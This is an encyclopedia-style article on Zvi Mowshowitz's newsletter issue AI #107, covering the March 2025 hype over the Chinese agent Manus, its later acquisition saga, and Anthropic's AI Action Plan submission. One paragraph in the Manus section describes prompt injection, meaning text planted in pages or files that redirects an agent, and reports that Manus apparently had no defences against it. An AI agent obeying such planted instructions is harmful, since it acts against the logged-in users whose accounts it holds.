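# Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #107: The Misplaced Hype Machine": the Manus hype and the AI Action Plan submissions of March 2025

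## The newsletter issue and the week it covered

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who has published a long weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence since early 2023. His issue of 13 March 2025, *AI #107: The Misplaced Hype Machine*, ended a week in which a new Chinese product called Manus dominated talk about AI and American AI companies were sending the White House their advice on federal policy. Mowshowitz thought Manus deserved very little of the attention. He also went through the advice from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and thought the company had asked for far too little. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sent in its advice on the day the issue appeared, and he attacked it in a separate post the following week.

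### The author and his outlook

Mowshowitz came to the subject from trading and professional Magic: The Gathering. The weekly AI issue is the main product of his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. Number 107 has 26 sections, and 14 of their headings reappear a week later in Mowshowitz's *AI #108* (2025), including "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" and "The Quest for Sane Regulations". Under each heading he quotes somebody, usually from a social media post or a document, and then gives his verdict in anything from one line to several paragraphs. He handled Anthropic's advice this way, copying out whole lists of recommendations and commenting after each.

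Readers can therefore see the words he is reacting to and easily catch a misreading. But he covers dozens of items a week and relies heavily on other people's tests of products. In #107 he doesn't report trying Manus himself. He does think he filters better than most. When the technology commentator Robert Scoble explained that he had relayed the excitement about Manus because he follows more than 20,000 people in AI, Mowshowitz answered that nobody can read that many critically. Mowshowitz follows fewer than 500, though he works at it full time.

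Mowshowitz's verdicts on policy depend on his view that AI could kill everyone and that the world is doing little to prevent it. In #107 he says he has come to treat it as basic that building a new kind of mind much smarter than humans is massively dangerous, and that the burden of proof should not fall on those who say so. The issue also covers a proposal by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, to cap the computing power that goes into AI. Mowshowitz grants that getting other countries to agree would be very hard, but says he knows of no scenario in which humanity survives that doesn't require something about as hard.

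Mowshowitz also wants useful AI to spread. In the same issue he complains that useful applications lag behind the models, criticizes Google for refusing harmless image requests, and worries that American regulation and suspicion will slow the adoption of AI in everyday work. He objects that the United States obstructs useful applications while neglecting precautions that would impose very little burden if done wisely.

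Some of the complaints depend on this outlook more than others. A reader who thinks AI poses no risk can still agree that Manus was a glitchy demo. But the complaint that Anthropic asked for too little depends on how big the problem is, so a reader who expects a milder future may find its modest list about right.

John Pressman, a writer on AI who had partly defended OpenAI's advice, went further and told Mowshowitz that someone who believes everyone is going to die cannot pose as a neutral observer. For such a person, telling the truth would be like telling an axe murderer where the victim is hiding (Kant's example), so readers should expect him to lie. In *More on Various AI Action Plans* (2025), Mowshowitz gave two reasons why he would not. He argued that people willing to deceive for the cause do not think well enough to work out what the cause requires, and that persuading governments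 of extraordinary claims is a game of many rounds in which even small deceptions backfire. This is a fair answer to the charge of lying but a weaker one to the charge of bias, since a sincere writer can still judge every document by the one question he cares about most.

### What the issue contains

The title refers to the hype around Manus, an agent that was, at its core, a wrapper around Anthropic's Claude. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code environment. A wrapper is a product made by adding software to a language model that another company trained. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps.

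In the same few days, OpenAI released tools for developers to build their own agents, and Google released Gemma 3, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Mowshowitz thought both mattered more than Manus. He called OpenAI's tools "the actual starting gun" and Gemma 3 probably the best open model of its kind, and noted that Google had done almost nothing to publicise it. He also reprinted a parody by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who made the same point by imagining how people would have announced Gemma 3 if it had been Chinese, with capital letters, sirens and China trembling.

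The "misplaced" in the title is a claim about where attention went, and Mowshowitz admits at the top of the issue that sorting the important from the unimportant will only get harder. His own coverage is a bit awkward for that claim, because he gave Manus a full post that Monday and two more sections that Thursday, while OpenAI's tools got seven sentences.

Most of the rest of the issue summarises the week's news. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, had found that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were about six months behind the leading American ones as agents on ordinary software tasks, and much further behind on a few research tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. Mowshowitz expected fast progress but said he would bet against that prediction. The issue also covered a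 survey of AI researchers and a four-hour podcast with the philosopher Will MacAskill, and included a job advertisement or two and some jokes.

A bill in the New York legislature, A06453, shows him handling legislation, and shows what he counts as a reasonable demand. Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly, had introduced it. It was about frontier models, which it defined as those that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million, and it applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on the computing for training. Universities and start-ups fell outside it. As Mowshowitz summarised the text, a developer above the line would have to:

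- write a safety and security protocol, follow it, and publish a redacted version;
- keep records of the protocol and of its tests;
- pay for an annual audit by a third party;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours;
- hold back any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

The bill also protected whistleblowers. Mowshowitz put off his usual line-by-line reading, but he thought it looked like a good bill and warned readers to watch for people who would wrongly claim that it hit academics and small companies. The bill put duties on private firms and had an auditor check them, whereas a few paragraphs earlier he had complained that Anthropic's recommendations on testing, as written, required nothing of any private company. Anthropic's response, as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #50*, did say that developers should have to test for critical national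 security risks if there was evidence that AI systems posed them. The bill became known as the RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments.

### The request for advice

Anthropic and OpenAI gave their advice in response to a public call that followed from Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025. The text in the Federal Register (2025) makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security 180 days to submit an AI Action Plan for achieving this. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had revoked three days earlier, and to suspend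 or rescind anything that obstructed the new policy. Neither the policy statement nor the instructions for the plan mention safety.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then asked the public what the plan should contain. The notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), came out on 6 February with a deadline of 15 March. Each person or institution could send one response of at most 15 pages. The plan was meant to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, and the notice described Biden's order as having hampered them in this way. Yet the suggested topics included risks, regulation and governance, and safety standards, and respondents could raise any other AI policy topic, so companies were free to discuss catastrophic risk.

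Respondents also had to agree that the government could reuse their text without attribution, which makes it hard to prove that a line in the finished plan came from a particular company.

The reported number of responses varies with the date. The law firm Mintz (2025) gave 8,755 on 21 March, and the Center for AI Safety said over 8,000. When the government published the comments in April, the White House (2025) reported over 10,000. The exact official count is 10,068, from NITRD, the federal research-coordination office that collected the responses. This count excludes duplicates and submissions that did not address the request.

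Only a few of the submissions came from companies building the most capable models. The Center for AI Safety compared the three that had been published, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and cautioned against taking them as full or even accurate statements of what the companies believe. They were political documents written for this administration. Mowshowitz did not dispute that, but he held that readers could learn a good deal about each organisation from how it handled the pressure to please its audience.

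The 180 days ended on 22 July 2025, and the White House released the plan the next day. Its full title is *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The House Science Committee's briefing paper for a hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), also calls it "Winning the AI Race". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page lists three pillars: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Half of its 30 headings come under innovation.

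### The order of events

Much of this happened within three weeks, and it is easy to credit #107 with things Mowshowitz wrote later.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 January | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 |
| 6 February | OSTP's request for advice appears |
| 6 March | Manus launches; Anthropic submits its advice |
| 10 March | Mowshowitz publishes his first post on Manus, "The Manus Marketing Madness" |
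| 13 March | OpenAI submits its advice; Mowshowitz publishes #107 |
| 15 March | The comment period closes |
| Week of 17 March | Mowshowitz publishes his criticism of OpenAI's advice |
| Week of 24 March | Mowshowitz publishes his post on Google and the Institute for Progress |
| 23 July | The White House unveils the AI Action Plan |

In #107, Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's advice and returns to Manus, which he had covered in his Monday post. He criticises OpenAI's advice separately, in *OpenAI #11: America Action Plan* (2025), after OpenAI (2025) announced its submission on 13 March. His coverage of OpenAI in #107 is fairly favourable. He welcomes its agent tools and recommends one of its safety papers, and the only negative item is a short one on its attempt to become a for-profit company.

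In #108, Mowshowitz promised to finish with three more submissions. These were from Google, the Institute for Progress (a think tank that works on innovation policy), and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned of extinction from AI for longer than almost anyone. The resulting post covers the first two at length and mentions MIRI only in a passing comparison.

By then he had softened his wording about Anthropic. In his 13 March heading he described the company as advising "anemically", but in the last of these posts, written after he had read OpenAI's advice, he called the same document "relatively strong". He kept his complaint, repeating in the OpenAI post that Anthropic had pushed existential risk, the danger that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes control from it, out of view.

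## Manus: what it was and whether the excitement was deserved

### How Manus worked

Manus came from Butterfly Effect, a Chinese start-up that most people in March 2025 called Monica, after its first product, a browser extension that let people use several companies' models in one place. The company raised $10 million in 2024 and turned to building an agent, according to Deutscher's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026).

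A user gave Manus a task in ordinary language, such as booking a trip or analysing some financial data. Manus then started a virtual computer (a simulated machine running on a server) with a web browser, a coding environment and a few other tools. A language model received the task and the state of this computer, then picked an action, such as opening a page, filling in a form or running some code. The software carried out the action and returned the result to the model, which picked the next action. This repeated until the model judged that it had finished.

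In *Why Manus Matters* (2025), published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball wrote that Manus used Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, no longer the company's newest model, and versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Ball then wrote about AI policy at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group. The start-up had fine-tuned the Qwen models, or trained them further for its own purposes, but Ball couldn't tell which model did which job. The scaffolding was open source. OpenAI's Operator, an agent already on sale, also controlled a browser on a virtual computer, but it had no coding environment.

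So "wrapper" is a fair description, though people disagreed about whether it was also a criticism. Mowshowitz used it to mean that there was very little in Manus beyond Claude. Ball thought disdain for wrappers was part of the problem. The models had been good enough for this all along, he argued, but nobody he knew of had shown it in public before Manus. On the podcast ChinaTalk, Shawn Wang, who runs a conference for engineers who build on top of models, said opinion had almost flipped, and people now saw the model as the commodity and the software around it as the valuable part. Wang's business depends on that being true. Either way, Manus ran on Claude, so it could not support the most excited claim about it, that Chinese labs had overtaken American ones at making models.

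### The launch and the benchmark scores

The company launched Manus with an English-language video in which its co-founder Yichao "Peak" Ji called it "the first general AI agent". But as Ball pointed out, OpenAI, Anthropic and numerous start-ups had already released general agents that could use a computer.

The public could not try Manus without an invitation code from the company, and the codes seem to have gone mostly to people with large online followings. Ball didn't get one and borrowed somebody else's account. Wang liked the product but told ChinaTalk he was somewhat suspicious of how well the launch had gone, with its influencer-only codes and breathless threads.

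Manus also did well on GAIA, a public benchmark of questions that an assistant can answer only by browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. According to *Autonomous Agents Firm Manus AI Regains Independence* (Cross, 2026), it scored 86.5% on the basic tasks and 57.7% on the complex ones, which puts it above OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. But Ball said he would choose Deep Research over Manus "any day" for research tasks. One possible explanation for the mismatch is that a company can tune its product to a public benchmark. Another is that GAIA's questions have short answers that a program can mark, while a person who asks for research mostly wants a good report.

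### Mowshowitz's case against it

Admirers called Manus the best general agent available, and Mowshowitz said it was neither the best nor available. He was right that it was not available, but the evidence on whether it was the best is mixed.

Ball had tried two tasks, one of which was to book a train on the website of Amtrak, the American passenger railway. Operator had consistently failed to do this. Manus managed it on the first attempt, though Ball stopped before paying because he didn't trust it with his card. He also saw it lose track during one task and fall into an endless loop in another. He concluded that it was the best computer-using agent he had tried, but that he had never tried one he would call "good". Ball acknowledged that two tasks is a tiny sample, but Wang reported on ChinaTalk that people in his circle had run Manus and Operator side by side and that Manus consistently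 won. Mowshowitz was therefore probably wrong about "best" for using websites, but probably right for research.

He also called Manus slow, with "atrocious unit economics", meaning that each task cost too much to run for what a customer would pay. He gave no figures, but a later Chinese report, Huxiu's *Manus完成超5亿美元融资* (2026), says expense was once the biggest complaint about Manus, so he was probably right.

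The charge that Manus "brazenly" broke terms of service is easier to support, because Anthropic does not allow Claude to be used in China. Ball thought Claude's presence inside Manus might be as big a story as the product. But the charge matters more for the company's future than for judging the agent's quality, since Anthropic could cut off its access to Claude.

Mowshowitz's most interesting complaint was that the makers had got Manus working on a few tasks that look good in a video and on little else. Such videos can be very misleading. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, a task takes 20 steps, and one mistake ruins it. The agent would succeed about 36% of the time (0.95^20), but somebody who recorded three attempts would have about a 74% chance of getting at least one clean run to post. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time would succeed 82% of the time,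 yet its video would look the same. Real agents sometimes notice a mistake and recover, so these figures are too low for a well-built one. Ball also chose the Amtrak booking himself, which is some evidence that Manus could do more than its makers had rehearsed.

Manus may also have been vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text placed in a web page or file to trick an agent into following someone else's instructions. An agent that reads whatever page it lands on while logged in to the user's accounts is an obvious target. Mowshowitz said that Manus made no attempt to defend against this. Nobody quoted in the debate had tested that claim by attacking Manus, but Ball knew of no published safety measures, and Rohit Krishnan, another guest on ChinaTalk, had looked for any statement by the chief executive about safety and found none. Given this, users would have been wise to assume that Manus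 was unprotected.

Mowshowitz's last premise was that other companies had built agents about as good or better but had chosen to keep working on them quietly, because they expected the big labs to "steamroll" anything that only half worked. He named no such company. Ball thought it quite likely that American firms had something similar or could easily make it, given how old the Claude model was. Wang gave a different reason why American firms had not released one. Agent builders had seen early projects like AutoGPT, which tried to do everything unsupervised, fail, while tools that did less on their own, such as the code editor Cursor, made a lot of money. If Wang was right, some American firms had no unreleased equivalent of Manus because they had decided it was a bad product to build.

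The forecaster Peter Wildeford complained that people were calling Manus a scam one day after calling it the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can). He thought it had made "genuine innovations" and seemed useful, but was not a massive advance. Mowshowitz quoted this and counted Wildeford as agreeing with him, because he judged Wildeford's longer post to be much closer to "scam" than to "AGI". Mowshowitz wrote that if an American start-up had made Manus, it would have been only a curiosity.

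### Does China put AI to use faster?

Ball agreed that Manus contained no technical breakthrough. He asked why nobody in America had shipped it, and answered in terms of technology diffusion, the spread of an existing technology into products and everyday work.

The argument starts from the work of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In the 19th century, Europe had the best research universities and led in science, but the United States was better at applying the science and gained as much or more economically. Ball thinks the United States is now in the position Europe was in then. Americans invented much of the technology behind lithium-ion batteries, solar panels and electric cars, but China has done the most with it.

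For AI, Ball adds that Chinese companies lean more towards open-weight models, which spread easily, that polls find Chinese consumers much keener on AI than Americans, and that the Chinese government pushes practical uses in industry. On the American side, he blames in particular the preoccupation with AGI and the threat of new state laws. People who expect next year's models to do everything have little reason to work hard at getting the most out of today's. As for the laws, the demonstration video showed Manus at work in hiring, property and finance, and more than 15 states were considering bills on algorithmic discrimination that could have required impact assessments and risk plans for such uses. None was in force, but Ball argues that the threat alone makes firms timid, though he admits he can't say by how much.

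Mowshowitz accepted that the legal hazards were real but denied that they explained anything here. He thought they would not stop a small start-up or even slow one down much. He also didn't think the industry was too distracted by AGI to build products, because he saw a great many companies making wrappers even while everyone warned them that there was little future in it.

The two also disagreed about shipping an agent with no guardrails. Ball applauded the "chutzpah" because you learn what goes wrong with agents by letting people use them. Mowshowitz said no sane man would use Manus for the tasks where it had an advantage. They agreed on the larger worry, that America is too slow to put its models to use.

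Manus seems to me a poor example for Ball's argument, whatever the merits of the rest. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, noted that the company aimed at foreign users first and that running Claude in China was illegal. So a Chinese team was selling an American model to foreigners. This shows that Chinese founders can build and market software, but it is very weak evidence about how fast Chinese offices and factories are taking up AI, which is what Ding's history is about.

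### Did Manus hurry OpenAI along?

Days after Manus appeared, OpenAI released tools for building agents. Its new Responses API let developers give a model web search, file search and control of a computer, and an open-source kit helped them assemble agents. Mowshowitz suggested that the hype around Manus had made OpenAI release the tools earlier than planned, which would make Manus a minor repeat of the shock DeepSeek caused in January.

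The only evidence he gives is the timing. Nobody could design and document all that, and plan the retirement of an older product, in less than a week, so the tools must have been nearly ready when Manus appeared. Operator, which could already control a browser, was on sale before Manus existed. Manus may have moved the release date, but by a few days or weeks at most. His own claim that American developers were already building agents, and waiting to release them until they worked, would also explain a March release without Manus.

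### Three other cases of misplaced attention

Mowshowitz thought Google's Gemma 3, unlike Manus, deserved more attention than it got. The largest version has 27 billion parameters and runs on a single H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. It scored 1338 on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Mowshowitz conceded that Arena was no longer a great test and that he couldn't say whether Gemma 3 beat DeepSeek's V3, only that it gave far more for the money. He relied on Google's announcement and a popularity vote, which are not obviously better evidence than Manus had from GAIA, but anybody could download Gemma 3 and check the claims, which they couldn't do with Manus.

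The hype about DeepSeek had a sound basis but went too far. METR, which had found the company's models weak as agents, confirmed that their scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, were legitimate. Yet on six research tasks DeepSeek's R1 did worse than even Claude 3 Opus, which was 11 months old. People had seen a model answer questions very well and assumed it would be as good at carrying out tasks. This may also explain why the makers of Manus built on Claude, even though doing so broke Anthropic's rules and they could have downloaded DeepSeek's models freely.

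Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within six months and almost all of it within twelve. This hype is harder to judge because Amodei had better information than his critics. Despite his doubts, Mowshowitz thought Amodei meant it, because he saw no benefit to Anthropic in exaggerating on this point.

Whether the forecast came true depends on whether "the code" means Anthropic's own code, that of firms which use AI heavily, or all the code in the world. In October 2025, a month after the six months ran out, Amodei said it had come true inside Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Nobody had shown anything like it for software in general. So Mowshowitz wins the bet if the forecast covered all code, but if it covered only Anthropic's, the result depends on how Anthropic counts, for instance whether it counts a line as AI-written when a programmer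 dictated it in detail and then corrected it.

### What became of Manus

Neither Ball nor Mowshowitz expected much from Manus. Ball suspected that everyone would soon forget it and thought the big labs' agents would very likely outcompete products like it easily.

The viral videos attracted Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, which led a $75 million investment that spring. The company moved its headquarters to Singapore and closed most of its Chinese operations. Within eight months of the launch, subscribers were paying it at a rate of $100 million a year, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). At the end of December 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Siegler's *Manus* (2025).

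The Chinese government did not accept that moving to Singapore had made Manus foreign. The commerce ministry began a review in January 2026, and on 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the top economic planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the sale, citing national security. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) attributes the order to a wish to keep American firms from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property. Meta maintained that the deal fully complied with the law.

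By June, Meta had cut off Manus's access to its data and told its own staff to stop using Manus, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Early investors, including Tencent, planned to buy the company back for the same $2 billion. In August, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created under Meta.

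None of this seems to have hurt sales. Huxiu, citing the news outlets Caixin and The Information, puts recurring revenue at $400–500 million by the end of June 2026, four or five times the December figure. In late September the company released Manus 2.0, along with Cue, an app that gives each agent its own phone number, email address and wallet. On 8 October it announced that it had raised more than $500 million, at a valuation that Bloomberg had reported as $4 billion.

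So people did not forget Manus, and no competitor has made it obsolete yet, though one still may. Meta has since released its own agent, Muse, which passed five million downloads in 22 days, and OpenAI has responded with one called dots. Some of Manus's old faults also remain. In August 2026, Cross still complained of unstable servers, opaque bills and results that vary from one run to the next.

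Revenue in 2026 doesn't show whether the product worked in March 2025. Mowshowitz judged the version people had that week fit only for a demo, and the loops and glitches Ball encountered partly support him. His claim that an American Manus would have been a mere curiosity looks much worse, as does the general warning that wrappers have little future. He also treated the marketing as a substitute for a product, but it helped fund one, because the videos brought in the investor.

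The history of Manus is also awkward for Ball's argument about technology diffusion. Manus, the supposed sign of China's edge, sold mainly outside China for its first year and a half, and an American company owned it for part of that time. Its founder, Xiao Hong, did not say until September 2026 that a version for the Chinese market was on the way. That version will arrive late. Tencent's WorkBuddy, the leading office agent in China, already gets about 21 million visits a month by Huxiu's count, and is better evidence for Ball's argument than Manus.

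After trying Manus, Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and AI enthusiast, raised his probability that AGI would arrive by the end of 2025 from 90% to 95%, and put it at 99.9% by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz replied that this was "very much not how any of this works". Manus was a new wrapper around an old Claude model, and it is hard to see how trying it could help anyone predict when a far better model would arrive. At the end of 2025, there was still no system that researchers generally accepted as AGI.

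## Anthropic's submission and the complaint that it asked for too little

### The forecast and the six requests

Anthropic (2025) began its ten pages of advice with a forecast. It told the White House that companies would build "powerful AI" during Trump's term, possibly "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". By its definition, such a system would:

- match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering;
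- use every interface open to a person doing digital work;
- reason on its own through tasks that take hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a very good employee would;
- control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

In the blog post that went with the submission, Anthropic was bolder and said it expected such systems "in late 2026 or early 2027".

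Anthropic then made six requests. The first was for the government to be able to test any powerful model, American or foreign, for national security dangers. That meant keeping the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models for serious risks, and giving the government's testers classified computing facilities and more expert staff. Anthropic had found that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet was getting better at helping with parts of biological weapons development, and that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making such weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious.

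Second, Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports, starting with the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay within the American limits. The H20 is worse than the H100 at training a new model but better at running one. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each word, so memory speed often limits how fast the model runs. The Institute for Progress (2025), which asked for the same control, put the H20's memory speed at 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100 and 1.6 for the best Chinese chip. Reasoning models write at length before they answer, and labs train new models partly on text generated by older ones. A chip that is good at running models had therefore become useful for building them too.

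Anthropic also wanted to change the AI diffusion rule, the January 2025 US export rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and these orders didn't count towards their country's cap. Anthropic thought smugglers would use this and asked for a lower limit, without proposing a figure. The Institute for Progress calculated that 60 shell companies ordering 1,700 chips each could bring in about 100,000, as many as the largest data centres then being built would hold. (Mowshowitz correctly names the H100 when summarising this request, but in his verdict he calls it the A100, an older and weaker chip.) Anthropic also asked that countries at high risk of smuggling sign an agreement with the United States before hosting more than 50,000 American chips, and that the export control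 bureau get more money for enforcement.

Anthropic proposed improving security at the labs through classified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances, and new standards for the computers that train models. It wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, about 4% of what all American power plants can generate. It proposed that the government identify every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to those tasks. It also wanted the Census Bureau to ask people and businesses about their use of AI, so that officials would notice if the economy began to change quickly.

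### The free action argument

In #107, Mowshowitz called this a "least you can do" agenda. He argued that nearly all of it consisted of free actions, policies that cost industry nothing and give up no other goal. AI companies need better security anyway, to protect their own property. The testing Anthropic described didn't require a company to tell the government that it was training a frontier model. He made an exception for export controls, which have real costs.

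He thought this didn't fit the forecast. Anthropic proposed almost no trade-offs, but a company that expects a country of geniuses in a data centre within two years, with all the dangers it has described, should be willing to give something up, or at least suggest that somebody should.

Mowshowitz put the point in terms of a production possibilities frontier, an economist's curve showing the best available combinations of two goods. His two goods were "America wins" and "we do not all lose". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government has four options:

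| Policy | Chance that America leads | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 60% | 80% |
| Free actions | 64% | 83% |
| Free actions, plus security and disclosure rules for labs | 66% | 88% |
| All of the above, plus delays for risky models | 60% | 93% |

Free actions improve both leadership and safety compared with having no plan. Adding the security and disclosure rules improves both further, so free actions alone are not on the frontier, and even a president who cared only about winning should add the rules. Only the delays involve a trade-off, giving up six points of leadership for five of safety. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic hadn't raised anything like the delays, and had also stopped short of measures that would help America win. He named transparency and security, without which nobody can safely deploy the technology.

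The argument works only if such rules exist, and the Institute for Progress gives a reason to think they do. American labs are racing one another, so a lab that spends enough to keep out Chinese state hackers risks falling behind the rest. No lab will do it alone, but a rule that binds all of them would let them improve security without losing ground to one another. A badly written rule could still slow every American lab while Chinese labs carried on, which would lower the 66% in the example. The point therefore holds only for good security rules.

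Mowshowitz supported every request except those about the H20 and the 1,700-chip threshold, on which he took no position. A week later, in *OpenAI #11*, he granted that the submission had "many thoughtful details" if one accepted its reduced ambition.

### How free the requests were

The requests would have placed almost no burden on AI developers, but some would have burdened other people. Mowshowitz wrote that, export controls aside, Anthropic didn't suggest spending money, but it did ask for "substantial AI acquisitions" in the president's budget, which would mean buying a product that Anthropic sells. Faster permits leave less time for environmental review, and Anthropic set no conditions on whether the 50 gigawatts came from gas or solar power. When the administration imposed the H20 control in April 2025, Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion.

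So the submission contained trade-offs, but they fell on everyone except the labs. This corrects Mowshowitz's wording and strengthens his complaint. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, pointed out that government testing would change little for Anthropic, which had already volunteered Claude 3.5 Sonnet for it. Jones also noted that the company's position on chips put it at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia, so Anthropic risked annoying powerful firms.

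Mowshowitz also didn't discuss Anthropic's conditional support for compulsory testing, the closest its submission comes to proposing a duty on private companies. But Anthropic didn't say how much evidence of danger would be enough. In the next paragraph it reported the worrying results on biological weapons from its own model, and a reader could fairly ask why those weren't sufficient.

Another objection came from a reader on the forum LessWrong, who complained under a copy of Anthropic's blog post that everything in it was about misuse and beating China. If AI were a car, the reader wrote, somebody should be talking about seatbelts and perhaps a speed limit. The full submission has one item that touches on accidents, a proposed study of how to keep "sufficient control" over highly agentic models. One study is very little for a company that says it worries about losing control of such systems.

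### Could Anthropic have asked for more?

The best defence is that Anthropic wrote for its audience. Vice President J.D. Vance had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Casey Newton, in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, noticed that Anthropic used the word "safety" only in the name of the AI Safety Institute. He compared the company to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, with national security as the peanut butter. (Newton disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.) Before the deadline, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Request for Information for a New US AI Action Plan (OSTP RFI)*, had advised people to present safety as a way to keep America ahead.

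Mowshowitz largely accepted that as a description. In *More on Various AI Action Plans*, he wrote that Anthropic was "strategically biting their tongue" and that everybody had to balance saying what was needed against being heard.

Anthropic's other statements suggest that Mowshowitz was right that it was biting its tongue. In October 2024 it argued that the law should make AI developers publish their safety policies, in an essay that the submission cites in a footnote. In the March 2025 submission, it asked the administration only to "encourage" companies to share more. In July, after the plan came out, Anthropic again called for mandatory transparency, including public reports on safety testing, and said it would have liked the plan to do more about this. The company evidently supported such a requirement throughout, but left it out of the one document in which the government had asked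 for its opinion.

Other groups asked for more and still used the administration's language. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, wanted developers of state-of-the-art models with government contracts to prove that they had robust safeguards against helping people make weapons of mass destruction. It also wanted labs with defence contracts to let the intelligence agencies try to break into their systems, and it asked for whistleblower protections. These proposals would impose duties on private companies, although a company could avoid the first two by not selling to the government.

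The Institute for Progress proposed that the government set up "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build AI data centres of at least five gigawatts in return for meeting strict security requirements. Anthropic asked for the power and the faster permits without offering anything similar. Mowshowitz was disappointed that the institute ignored existential risk, but he thought its list of proposals was pretty good and suspected it of slipping in some that would help with that risk anyway.

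MIRI was the most open about extinction. According to MIRI's own summary, *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, it recommended coordinating with China on AI governance and restricting the spread of dangerous AI. But it also tailored its case, stressing that its advice would be good for the country whatever one thought about extinction. Two months later, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI researchers went much further. They wanted the United States to build the ability to halt dangerous AI work and prepare for international agreements, and they judged the risk of catastrophe unacceptable on every other path they considered.

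The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) made the boldest attempt to combine large demands with the president's own concerns. It called for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control and for mandatory off-switches, presenting both as ways to protect the presidency from losing power to an out-of-control AI.

The July plan contained neither, but it did include some things that Anthropic hadn't requested. It made research into interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and into controlling AI systems a federal priority. The Institute for Progress had asked for a large interpretability programme, and Anthropic praised the result in July without having proposed it in March. The plan also said that institutions with federal research money should have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders, which is close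 to what Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted. The administration was evidently willing to accept some safety research and even some mandates, so Anthropic could have asked for more than it did.

### What became of the requests

The AI Safety Institute's survival was in doubt when Anthropic asked for it to be preserved. Newton wrote that the administration was gutting it, but Mowshowitz thought it had escaped the mass firing of recent hires. Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report* relayed a report that the institute's parent agency had removed the words "AI safety" from its directives. Dean Ball defended the institute, arguing that it had no regulatory powers, employed excellent technical people and had published nothing that suggested a progressive social agenda. He joined OSTP that April and helped write the AI Action Plan.

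In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center kept testing frontier models for national security risks, and the AI Action Plan endorsed this work. Anthropic got what it wanted, but several other groups had asked for the same thing, so it can't take sole credit.

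Anthropic mostly lost on chips. The administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, as Anthropic had recommended, but reversed the decision in July. Anthropic objected that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory speed and that the sales would make up for China's shortage of AI chips. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the U.S. government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's raw computing power, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a 25% share.

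The Commerce Department announced the repeal of the AI diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The repeal removed the 1,700-chip threshold, but not in the way Anthropic had hoped, because the older rules that stayed in force let exporters send any number of chips to a country such as Malaysia without a licence. The administration preferred deals with individual governments, including one in which the United Arab Emirates promised to prevent the diversion of American technology. The July plan did call for stronger enforcement and for features that reveal a chip's location.

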